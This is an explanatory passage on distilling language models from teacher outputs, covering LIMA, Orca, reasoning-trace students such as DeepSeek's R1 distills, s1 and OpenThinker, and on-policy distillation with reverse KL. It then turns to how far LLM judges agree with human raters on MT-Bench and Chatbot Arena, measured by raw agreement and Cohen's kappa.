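If fine-tuning mainly draws out existing knowledge, a small number of good examples should be enough. In the same month as the Berkeley study, Meta researchers and their collaborators tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 examples (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *LIMA*). People had written nearly all the answers, so this was not imitation training. Most answers came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining (its original training on raw text) and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with users.

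Crowd workers rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. LIMA also beat a version of Alpaca trained from the same base model on 52 times as many examples. In a separate experiment, ChatGPT graded the answers of a 7B model. Training on 16 times as many examples did not improve the grades, but filtering the examples for quality did.

The strongest evidence for the hypothesis is how LIMA improved at conversation. Its 1,000 training examples each had a single turn, and it often lost track of longer exchanges. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the training data, the share of replies they considered excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations are too few to teach a model how dialogue works, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining.

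LIMA therefore supports the Berkeley group's account of fine-tuning. But its results are mostly preference ratings, which the Berkeley study found to be a poor guide to accuracy. LIMA also won or tied against GPT-4 in only 43% of cases, and raters preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, checked the preference ratings against test scores. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems, then tested both on GSM8K. They repeated the comparison on questions that take two steps to answer, this time training the second copy on such questions.

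| | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge prefers LIMA data | Judge prefers task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

The judge, GPT-4o, nearly always preferred the less accurate model's chatbot-style answers to the mathematics problems. The gap in accuracy means that on at least 31.8% of the problems, only the model trained on mathematics was right. Since the judge chose that model 0.24% of the time, it failed to pick the only correct answer on at least 31% of the test. On the two-step questions, its preference agreed with the accuracy scores, so the effect of style on a judge's choices varies with the task.

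Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting mistakes had largely stopped declining after 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full set of 7,500 mathematics problems. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

Part of the disagreement comes from vague wording, because the hypothesis doesn't specify how well a model has to perform. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made it measurable by looking for the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the base model. Any training data, prompts or new weights count towards the program's length. Olmo3-32B, an open model, scored below 30% on GSM8K without adaptation, and a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised this to 72.2%. A program that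 short is far too small to contain the mathematics, which must already have been in the model.

Reaching a model's highest score can take much more information. For SmolLM3, a smaller open model, accuracy on GSM8K levelled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. A little information brings out much of what a base model can do, but the last gains need far more, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no conflict with the finding that more examples keep helping. They could find only upper limits on the program size needed, since a shorter program might always exist.

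Even so, post-training changes more than format. *Represented but misread* (2026) traced such changes to the early layers of language models, where they altered how the models used a text to answer a question about it. The hypothesis held for how the models represented the text, but not for the models as a whole. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on good enough examples can pass on behaviour that the student would not have produced on its own.

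## Explanations and reasoning traces: how later students gained ability

Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT broadly might take a far larger and more varied dataset than theirs. Less than two weeks later, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft published *Orca* (2023), which quoted the "false promise" conclusion and argued against it. Their evidence was a student trained on a dataset of that kind, with six million answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, many of which explained how to reach the result.

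### Orca: six million answers with explanations

The prompts came from FLAN-v2, a public collection of language tasks such as answering questions about a passage. A model often answers such a task in a word or two, which teaches a student little about how to solve it. The researchers therefore added one of 16 system messages (instructions that come before the user's request) to each prompt. For example, they asked the teacher to think step by step and justify its answer, or to explain as if to a five-year-old. The student, like Vicuna, was a LLaMA-13B model. They trained it first on five million answers from ChatGPT and then on one million from GPT-4.

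The researchers tested it on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, and on AGIEval, a set of questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT.

| | Vicuna-13B | Orca-13B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard | 23.3 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 67.4 |
| AGIEval | 29.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 62.0 |

GPT-4 also judged the models' answers to open-ended prompts, using the Vicuna team's method. Orca reached 95% of ChatGPT's score, about 10 points more than Vicuna. The gap was much wider on the exams. On Big-Bench Hard, Vicuna had 48% of ChatGPT's score and Orca had 102%, so the judge's percentages alone would have hidden most of the improvement.

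Orca showed that a 13B student could gain accuracy across many tasks, which broad imitation had failed to achieve in May 2023. It is less clear how much the explanations contributed, because Orca also had far more data than Vicuna, and FLAN's tasks resemble exam questions more closely than ShareGPT's conversations do. Vicuna's score of 23.3 on Big-Bench Hard is also roughly what guessing would score, so part of its deficit may come from answers in the wrong format.

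### Collecting and checking reasoning traces

Orca's explanations were mostly finished solutions without false starts. The larger gains came when developers could train students on the traces of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In a trace, the model may try a method, find a mistake, go back, and check the result another way. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such a model in January 2025, along with six students trained on its output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made the training data.

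The researchers collected problems with known answers and sampled several traces for each from an intermediate version of R1, saved after the first of its two rounds of reinforcement learning. A program compared the final answers with the known ones. When a fixed rule could not check a response, another DeepSeek model judged whether it was correct by comparing it with the known answer. The researchers discarded every wrong response, a procedure called rejection sampling. They also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

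Sampling several times per problem makes the data better than the teacher's average attempt. If a teacher solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, eight attempts will include at least one correct answer 94% of the time. The check covers only the final answer, though, so a trace that reaches the right number through a faulty step can stay in the data.

This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. The researchers added about 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing and translation. The examples average 5,355 tokens, so the whole set has about 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times as many as the largest imitation dataset in the Berkeley study. The students then learned from it in the same way as Vicuna.

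Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, took the opposite approach and looked for the smallest dataset that would work. They gathered 59,029 questions and generated a trace for each with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. After removing faulty examples, they dropped every question that either of two untrained Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They sorted these by subject, then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favoring those with long traces. The final 1,000 questions covered 50 subjects.

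Fine-tuning a 32B model on the 1,000 selected reasoning traces took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Choosing 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or variety, gave much worse results. Training on the full pool gave no substantial improvement over the selected 1,000. The researchers kept traces with wrong answers, and their grader marked only 53.6% of the final set as correct.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested each choice in the procedure separately, in more than 1,000 experiments. In most of them, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and measured the result on eight tests. Several of their findings went against common practice:

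- Questions from the one or two best sources worked better than a mixture of 8 or 16.
- Sixteen answers to each question worked about as well as one answer each to many more questions, so developers can enlarge a dataset without finding new problems.
- Removing answers that looked wrong did not help. For mathematics, students averaged 40.0 after a GPT model had checked the answers and 41.6 after the researchers had removed the same number at random.
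- QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on most of the tests.

They combined the best choices into a dataset of 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 were in mathematics.

### What the students scored

The most common test of these students is the AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so sounding confident does not raise a student's score. MATH-500 has 500 easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

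| Student | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| s1-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
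| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 1,200,000 | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | | | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

Before training, the model behind s1 scored 26.7 on the AIME, 84.0 on MATH-500 and 49.0 on GPQA Diamond. Its teacher scored 60.0 on the AIME. When running the trained s1 model, Muennighoff and colleagues raised its AIME score to 56.7 by blocking the end marker whenever it was about to stop reasoning and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after "Wait" and found three. The gains levelled off after about six repetitions, and more could send the model into loops.

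Small differences in these scores mean little. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and two research groups measured Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before further training, at 26.7 and 16.7 on the same 30 problems. The test setup matters too. Guha and colleagues reported that OpenThinker3-7B beat DeepSeek's 7B student by 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond, where they measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2. DeepSeek had measured it at 49.1, which would reduce the lead to 4.6 points. OpenThinker3-7B's 15.3-point lead on the 2025 AIME, which Guha and colleagues kept out of their experiments until the end, is better evidence that their data were an improvement.

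Even with these reservations, the change from 2023 is large, because all of these students improved on problems where the style of the answer doesn't affect the score.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning on the small model

A developer can also skip the teacher and train the small model as DeepSeek trained R1, by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, samples 16 answers to a question, gives each a reward r, and computes

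A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The correct answers get A = 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

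In *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers ran more than 10,000 steps of this training on Qwen2.5-32B and compared the result with the 32B student:

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the 32B model | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Training on R1's traces | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

They concluded that small models need enormous computing power to learn this way and may still do worse. Their early attempts with a 7B model brought no meaningful gain on the AIME, because the model repeated itself as its answers grew longer. A later attempt with Qwen2-Math-7B, whose original training included extra mathematics, reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary chat version. The results of reinforcement learning therefore also depended heavily on the starting model.

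The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher. Someone has to train a strong reasoning model by reinforcement learning before anyone can copy its traces. DeepSeek's researchers thought that advancing beyond existing abilities would still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning. The two methods can also be combined. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on its students but expected that it would improve them substantially.

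One explanation for the gap is that the teacher's traces contain methods the small model would rarely find by itself. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compared word use in AIME solutions. Its distilled model used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions at a rate closer to R1's than the model trained by reinforcement learning alone did. But word counts cannot show that these expressions caused the better results.

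### On-policy distillation

Long traces aggravate a weakness of all imitation data, which is that the student never practises continuing from its own mistakes.

On-policy distillation changes who writes the training text. The student answers the prompt, and the teacher reads the answer and assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues introduced a general version for language models in work published in 2024, and the company Thinking Machines Lab popularised it in 2025. The usual loss is

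L = E[ (1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ) ]

The student and the teacher assign token v at position t the probabilities p(v) and q(v), respectively, given the prompt and everything the student has written so far. The inner sum covers the vocabulary, the outer sum covers the n tokens of the answer, and E is the average over answers that the student samples. The inner sum is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL, which is zero when the two distributions are the same.

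Training on the teacher's text approximates the forward version, Σ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) ), which weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. The two versions favour different compromises when a student is too small to match its teacher everywhere. In the example about the sky at dusk, the teacher gave "red" 0.60, "orange" 0.39 and "square" 0.01. Here are two imperfect students:

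| | red | orange | square | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Broad student | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Forward KL favours the broad student, which covers everything the teacher might write but produces "square" in three of ten attempts. Reverse KL favours the narrow student, which almost never writes "orange" but rarely writes nonsense. *Muted Distillation* (2026) calls reverse KL mode-seeking, because the loss penalises the student for tokens to which the teacher gives low probability, but hardly at all for good alternatives the student has dropped. This suits mathematics, where one good solution is enough, but could make a student's creative writing less varied.

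The inner sum takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens or more. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), the most widely used version scores only the token the student wrote, using log q − log p. If the broad student writes "square", the score is log(0.01/0.30) = −3.40, and if it writes "red", the score is log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. Training then uses the score as a reward, so each of several thousand tokens gets its own, whereas reinforcement learning with a checked answer gives one reward for the whole trace.

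It may seem that the single-token version should give the wrong gradient, because p appears in the loss twice, once as a weight and once inside the logarithm. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) shows why it works. By the product rule, the gradient has two parts. The part from the logarithm is

Σ p(v) ∇ log p(v) = Σ ∇p(v) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is the average of log(p/q) ∇ log p(v) over tokens drawn from the student, so a single drawn token gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gets the same gradient without treating the score as a reward, by minimising half the square of log(p/q).

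The method reduces compounding errors because the student practices recovering from its own mistakes during training. If the student writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and continues, a good teacher then assigns a low probability to using the 54 and a higher one to going back to correct it.

Results from imitation learning in robotics suggest how large the benefit could be. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed in 2011 that training on states the learner itself reaches can reduce the worst-case total error from about εT² to about εT, where ε is the error rate and T is the number of steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a trace of 1,000 steps, the worst case falls from about 1,000 errors, one at every step, to about one. The lower figure assumes that the teacher can recover from a single mistake with little further error.

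The Qwen team at Alibaba compared the methods directly in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It started from an 8B student that had already trained on teachers' text and continued in two ways:

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours for the added stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on teachers' text | 55.0 | 55.6 | |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

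On-policy distillation produced the better student with a tenth of the computation. The first stage still matters, because a student is scored only on what it writes. If it never rechecks a result, the single-token version can't reward rechecking. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher didn't write, which the owners of closed models generally don't provide.

### On-policy distillation in 2026

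Much of the work in 2026 deals with cases where the method fails. The scores are only as good as the teacher's judgment of text it would not have written. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers have to examine how reliable the scores are on the student's own text, since that is the text the teacher has to score. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) attributes some failures to learning signals that vanish during training. Its experiments compare only the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability, a compromise between the full sum and a single token.

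Developers also use several teachers at once. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a setup in which a routing function sends each prompt to the teacher for its subject, so one student can learn mathematics from one model and programming from another.

If several teachers cover the same prompt, the choice of loss determines how the student combines them. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that reverse KL leads to a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities for whole answers. For example, suppose two equally weighted teachers give an answer probabilities of 90% and 1%, and both put the rest on the same alternative. The ordinary average is 45.5%, but the geometric mean, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1, is 23%. One teacher can therefore nearly exclude an answer by giving it a very low probability.

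*Muted Distillation*, from November 2026, applies the method to agents, which act over many turns. Normally the teacher receives the student's reasoning and the action that follows, and the loss covers both. The paper's version hides the reasoning from the teacher to try to train agents that use fewer tokens.

### Whether the form of a trace matters more than its correctness

Lippmann and Yang (2025) concluded in *Style over Substance* that distilled reasoning depends significantly on surface patterns in the traces. They identified patterns that recur in successful traces, such as characteristic words and a regular order of steps, and built artificial traces that copied them. Students trained on the artificial traces did about as well as students trained on a reasoning model's real ones, even when the researchers altered the artificial traces to lead to wrong answers.

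In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged reasoning traces in various ways to see which properties mattered. They started with 4,618 correct traces from an early version of QwQ-32B and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each altered set. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 56.7 |
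| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 |

The researchers concluded that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of its individual steps matters little. The evidence for structure is good. Shuffling a trace removes the whole gain, even though every sentence is still there. A student trained on traces with two thirds of their steps deleted used reasoning words 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but scored only 53.5, so adopting the vocabulary is not enough. The last row also suggests that clean explanations like those Orca learned from add little to a 2024 model, which has presumably seen many already.

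The claim about content is weaker. A trace with a wrong final answer may still have mostly correct steps, and the student trained on traces with entirely random digits collapsed, so content does matter once enough of it is wrong. The tests are also too small to measure a modest effect. Students trained on correct traces and those trained on wrong ones differed by 3.2 points, and three AIME problems account for 2.5 of them. But Guha and colleagues found no significant benefit in removing answers that looked wrong, and s1 improved greatly although a grader judged nearly half of its training traces incorrect.

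Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, changed the teacher's style as it wrote, for example by steering it towards dense jargon or needless digressions. This largely preserved the correctness of its answers, but students trained on the altered text learned less. The result supports the view that form matters, although a digression changes the line of argument as well as the style.

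"Style" also means something different here than in the Berkeley study. The student models of 2023 copied lists and a confident tone, which impressed raters but did not help solve problems. Backtracking after a contradiction is also a matter of form, but it catches errors, and AIME scores rise with it. The most likely explanation is that the base model already had most of the mathematics, and the traces taught it to spend longer on a problem and check its work. Two findings fit this account. Li, Cao and colleagues found that updating fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well as updating all of them, and Hu, Lu and colleagues obtained gains with fewer than 920 examples in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*

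A student can learn to reason at length without learning which problems need it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people needed for the same problems. In reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.64. The match was significantly worse in distilled students, and the study describes them as copying the length of the teacher's reasoning without its logic. The students still answered 90% of the problems correctly on average, so the loss was mainly in how they divided their effort among problems.

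### Small students and strong teachers

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison was between long reasoning traces from one 32B teacher and short solutions from another. A second was between short solutions from a 72B teacher and short solutions from a 3B teacher. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests for some of the students.

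| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Long traces helped the 32B student by 13.7 points and hurt the 1.5B student by 7.1. The teacher's size had a less consistent effect, and larger teachers clearly hurt only the smallest students. Training the 3B student on one part long traces to four parts short solutions raised its score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone.

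DeepSeek's 1.5B student seems to contradict this, since it learned from very long traces and still beat GPT-4o in mathematics. But it had about a hundred times as many examples, and its base model was a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. Li, Yue and colleagues found that long traces hurt such a version much less than they hurt the general 1.5B model. They suspect small models struggle mainly because they lack the subject knowledge to follow the steps.

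Work from 2026 puts more weight on how well the training text suits the student. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (ICML 2026) found that solutions polished by a stronger model often got higher quality scores from a judge but trained small models worse than the small models' own solutions did. The paper attributes this to a style that is harder for the student to learn. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning rewards a teacher for solving problems but doesn't train it to write traces that are easy to follow. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the mismatch exists but questions whether the usual tests show how much it matters when choosing a model to deploy.

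### What survives of the 2023 conclusion

The claim that imitation transfers only style does not hold for these students. The Berkeley group's advice to build better base models has held up better. DeepSeek trained all six of its students on the same data, but their AIME scores ranged from 28.9 to 72.6. Size explains much of this variation but not all of it, since the 32B Qwen student scored slightly higher than the 70B Llama student.

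The finding that imitation helps on tasks the data cover has also held up. Guha and colleagues trained the same 7B model on 31,600 examples from one subject at a time. These are the results for a leading source of questions in each:

| Training questions | Programming tests | Mathematics tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 27.5 | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 12.4 | 58.8 | 45.6 |
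| Physics | 11.9 | 50.9 | 43.2 |

Mathematics traces helped with science at least as much as physics traces did, so what a student learns can carry over to a related subject. Mathematics traces did not replace programming traces, however. DeepSeek's smallest student beat GPT-4o by 19.6 points on the AIME but trailed it by 16.1 on GPQA Diamond, and only about 1% of its training examples were science. It scored only 16.9 on LiveCodeBench, compared with GPT-4o's 32.9, even though about a quarter of its examples were programming problems. The 7B student trained on the same examples reached 37.6, so a student's gains depend on what its base model can already do as well as on how well the teacher's examples cover the task.

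## How far judges agree with people, and what agreement proves

Most requests to a chatbot, unlike tests such as the AIME, have no answer key. Developers kept using model judges for these requests, although the Vicuna team had not compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's. In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues, who included members of that team, made this comparison using two large collections of human votes.

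### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

MT-Bench is the set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 graded the newer Vicuna model. The researchers wrote ten questions for each of eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the questions. The researchers recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, who each compared pairs of unnamed models on at least 20 questions. LMSYS (2023), the group behind the project, published the resulting 3,000 or so expert votes in July, and later studies of judges have reused them.

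Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type any prompt and receive answers from two unnamed models. They vote for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month, and the researchers sampled 3,000 for the comparison with judges. The Arena covers whatever its visitors want to ask, but it gives researchers less control over the questions and raters than MT-Bench does.

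Zheng and colleagues regarded human preference as the gold standard but found it slow and expensive to collect. They paid raters $20 for judging 20 questions. LMSYS's June 2023 leaderboard listed 28 models, and comparing every pair on all 80 questions would cost about $30,000 at that rate, with only one rater per comparison. A model judge is cheap enough to run again whenever a new model appears, and its output includes an explanation of each verdict. They also expected strong models' verdicts to match people's preferences, because developers often train these models on human ratings.

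### Agreement above 80 percent

With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the expert raters on 85% of votes about the first answers in MT-Bench, while two raters agreed with each other on 81%. In the Arena, GPT-4 agreed with visitors on 87% of votes. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other.

GPT-4 could agree with people more often than they agreed with each other without being a better rater than the average person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues point this out, and they use the agreement between individual raters and the majority as an upper limit for the judge. That limit was 90% without ties and 81% with them, compared with 85% and 66% for GPT-4. The limit is generous because each rater's own vote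 counts towards the majority.

GPT-4's agreement with people also depended on how close the two models were in quality. It was nearly 100% when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% for the closest pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A claim that two models are equally good is about a close pair, so the overall figure of 85% overstates how well a judge can test that claim.

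Averaging over many questions cancels out some of the disagreement, and GPT-4's grades put the models on the LMSYS leaderboard in much the same order as the Arena's voters did. The orders differed near the top, where GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5 an average grade of 7.94, slightly above the 7.90 and 7.85 it gave Anthropic's Claude-v1 and Claude-instant-v1. Arena voters preferred both Claude models to GPT-3.5, and Claude-v1's lead over GPT-3.5 in the ratings corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons between the two.

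When raters disagreed with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. But the raters did not see an equally fluent argument for the other answer, so the result may partly reflect how persuasive the explanations were.

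### Cohen's kappa

Two people who choose between A and B by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random, each in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Zheng and colleagues did not report κ, but they put chance agreement at 50% without ties and 33% with them, which is enough for an estimate:

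| First answers in MT-Bench | Agreement | Chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people, without ties | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Two people, without ties | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 and people, with ties | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |
| Two people, with ties | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |

The same judge therefore has an agreement of 85% or a κ of 0.49, depending on the measure and on the treatment of ties.

κ can be low even when raters agree on most items. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two raters who both use one label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a κ slightly below zero. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), three raters agreed 97.6% of the time that a more formal wording left a claim's meaning unchanged, but a version of κ for several raters was only 0.324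 because nearly every label was "same". *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves κ out for this reason. Readers need to know how often each label occurs to interpret either κ or the percentage of agreement.

### Twenty-one judges in 2026

*Reliability without Validity* (June 2026) applied κ on a much larger scale, to about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges from nine companies. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but κ was only 0.376 to 0.511. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest κ, with 84.9% agreement. The study calls the gap between agreement and κ "kappa deflation" and attributes it to chance agreement, which it puts at about one third for MT-Bench's three labels (A, B and tie).

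That explanation does not fit the numbers. If chance agreement is one third, an agreement of 0.849 gives a κ of 0.77. If ties are excluded and chance agreement is one half, κ is 0.70. Both values are well above 0.511.

The likely reason is that the two figures cover different comparisons. The study measures agreement only on comparisons in which people picked a winner, so missing a tie doesn't lower a judge's agreement. Its κ appears to use all three labels, so every missed tie counts as a disagreement.

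The study doesn't state how common ties were, but the counts that Chen and colleagues give for the published votes imply about 23%. Suppose that share applies here and that people chose A and B equally often. A judge that matches 84.9% of the decided votes and never calls a tie would agree with people on 65% of all votes. Chance agreement would be 38%, so

κ = (0.65 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.43

If the judge also correctly labelled one tie in six, κ would rise to about 0.51, the figure reported for Gemini. Ties can therefore explain the whole difference between 0.70 and 0.511. The gap between 84.9% and 0.511 is 34 points, of which about 15 come from correcting for chance and 19 from including ties again.

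RewardBench, another benchmark in the study, provides a check because every pair has a preferred answer. The simple calculation gives a κ of 0.88 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had 94.0% agreement, and the study reports 0.879. For the other judges, the calculated κ is within 0.05 of the reported value.

So a κ near 0.5 on MT-Bench mostly reflects trouble with ties, which people have too. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement on the 761 MT-Bench comparisons that had at least two human votes. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of κ that here counts "A" against "B" as a bigger disagreement than "A" against "tie". Alpha was 0.478 between people and 0.396 between GPT-4 and people, so GPT-4 did not quite reach the human level on this measure.

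A tie can also mean different things. Zheng and colleagues told their raters to use the tie button sparingly, but recorded a tie for GPT-4 whenever its verdict changed with the order of the answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared eight judges on answers containing advertising and found that they called ties at very different rates, which changed both raw agreement and κ. Claims that a student is "equal or better" count ties in its favour, so they rely on the label that raters and judges agree on least.

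### Rankings that change with the benchmark

The ranking of the judges in *Reliability without Validity* depends heavily on the benchmark. The table compares some of these judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose labels mark the objectively correct answer.

| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | κ, MT-Bench | κ, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 |
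| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 0.715 |

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, moved furthest. Based on the published κ values, it fell 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. The main text gives the same figure, but the abstract incorrectly gives 14.

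This instability is partly due to the judges' close scores on MT-Bench. Of the other 20 judges, 13 have a κ within 0.03 of Llama's, so tiny differences decide the order. The change on JudgeBench is too large to explain that way. Llama was slightly ahead of Minimax M2.7 on MT-Bench but 0.43 behind it on JudgeBench.

The three OpenAI models in the table, released between May 2024 and March 2026, show the same pattern. Their κ on JudgeBench nearly doubled, from 0.309 to 0.606, while on MT-Bench it went from 0.451 to 0.457. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with MT-Bench's raters would have seen almost no difference between the three models. The study switched off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so some of these judges might do better in normal use.

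### Agreement with people who miss errors

Agreement with people is evidence that a judge predicts their preferences. It may not show that the judge can recognise a model's ability, because the people may have missed errors. Crowd workers in the Berkeley study, for example, often rated confident but inaccurate answers highly.

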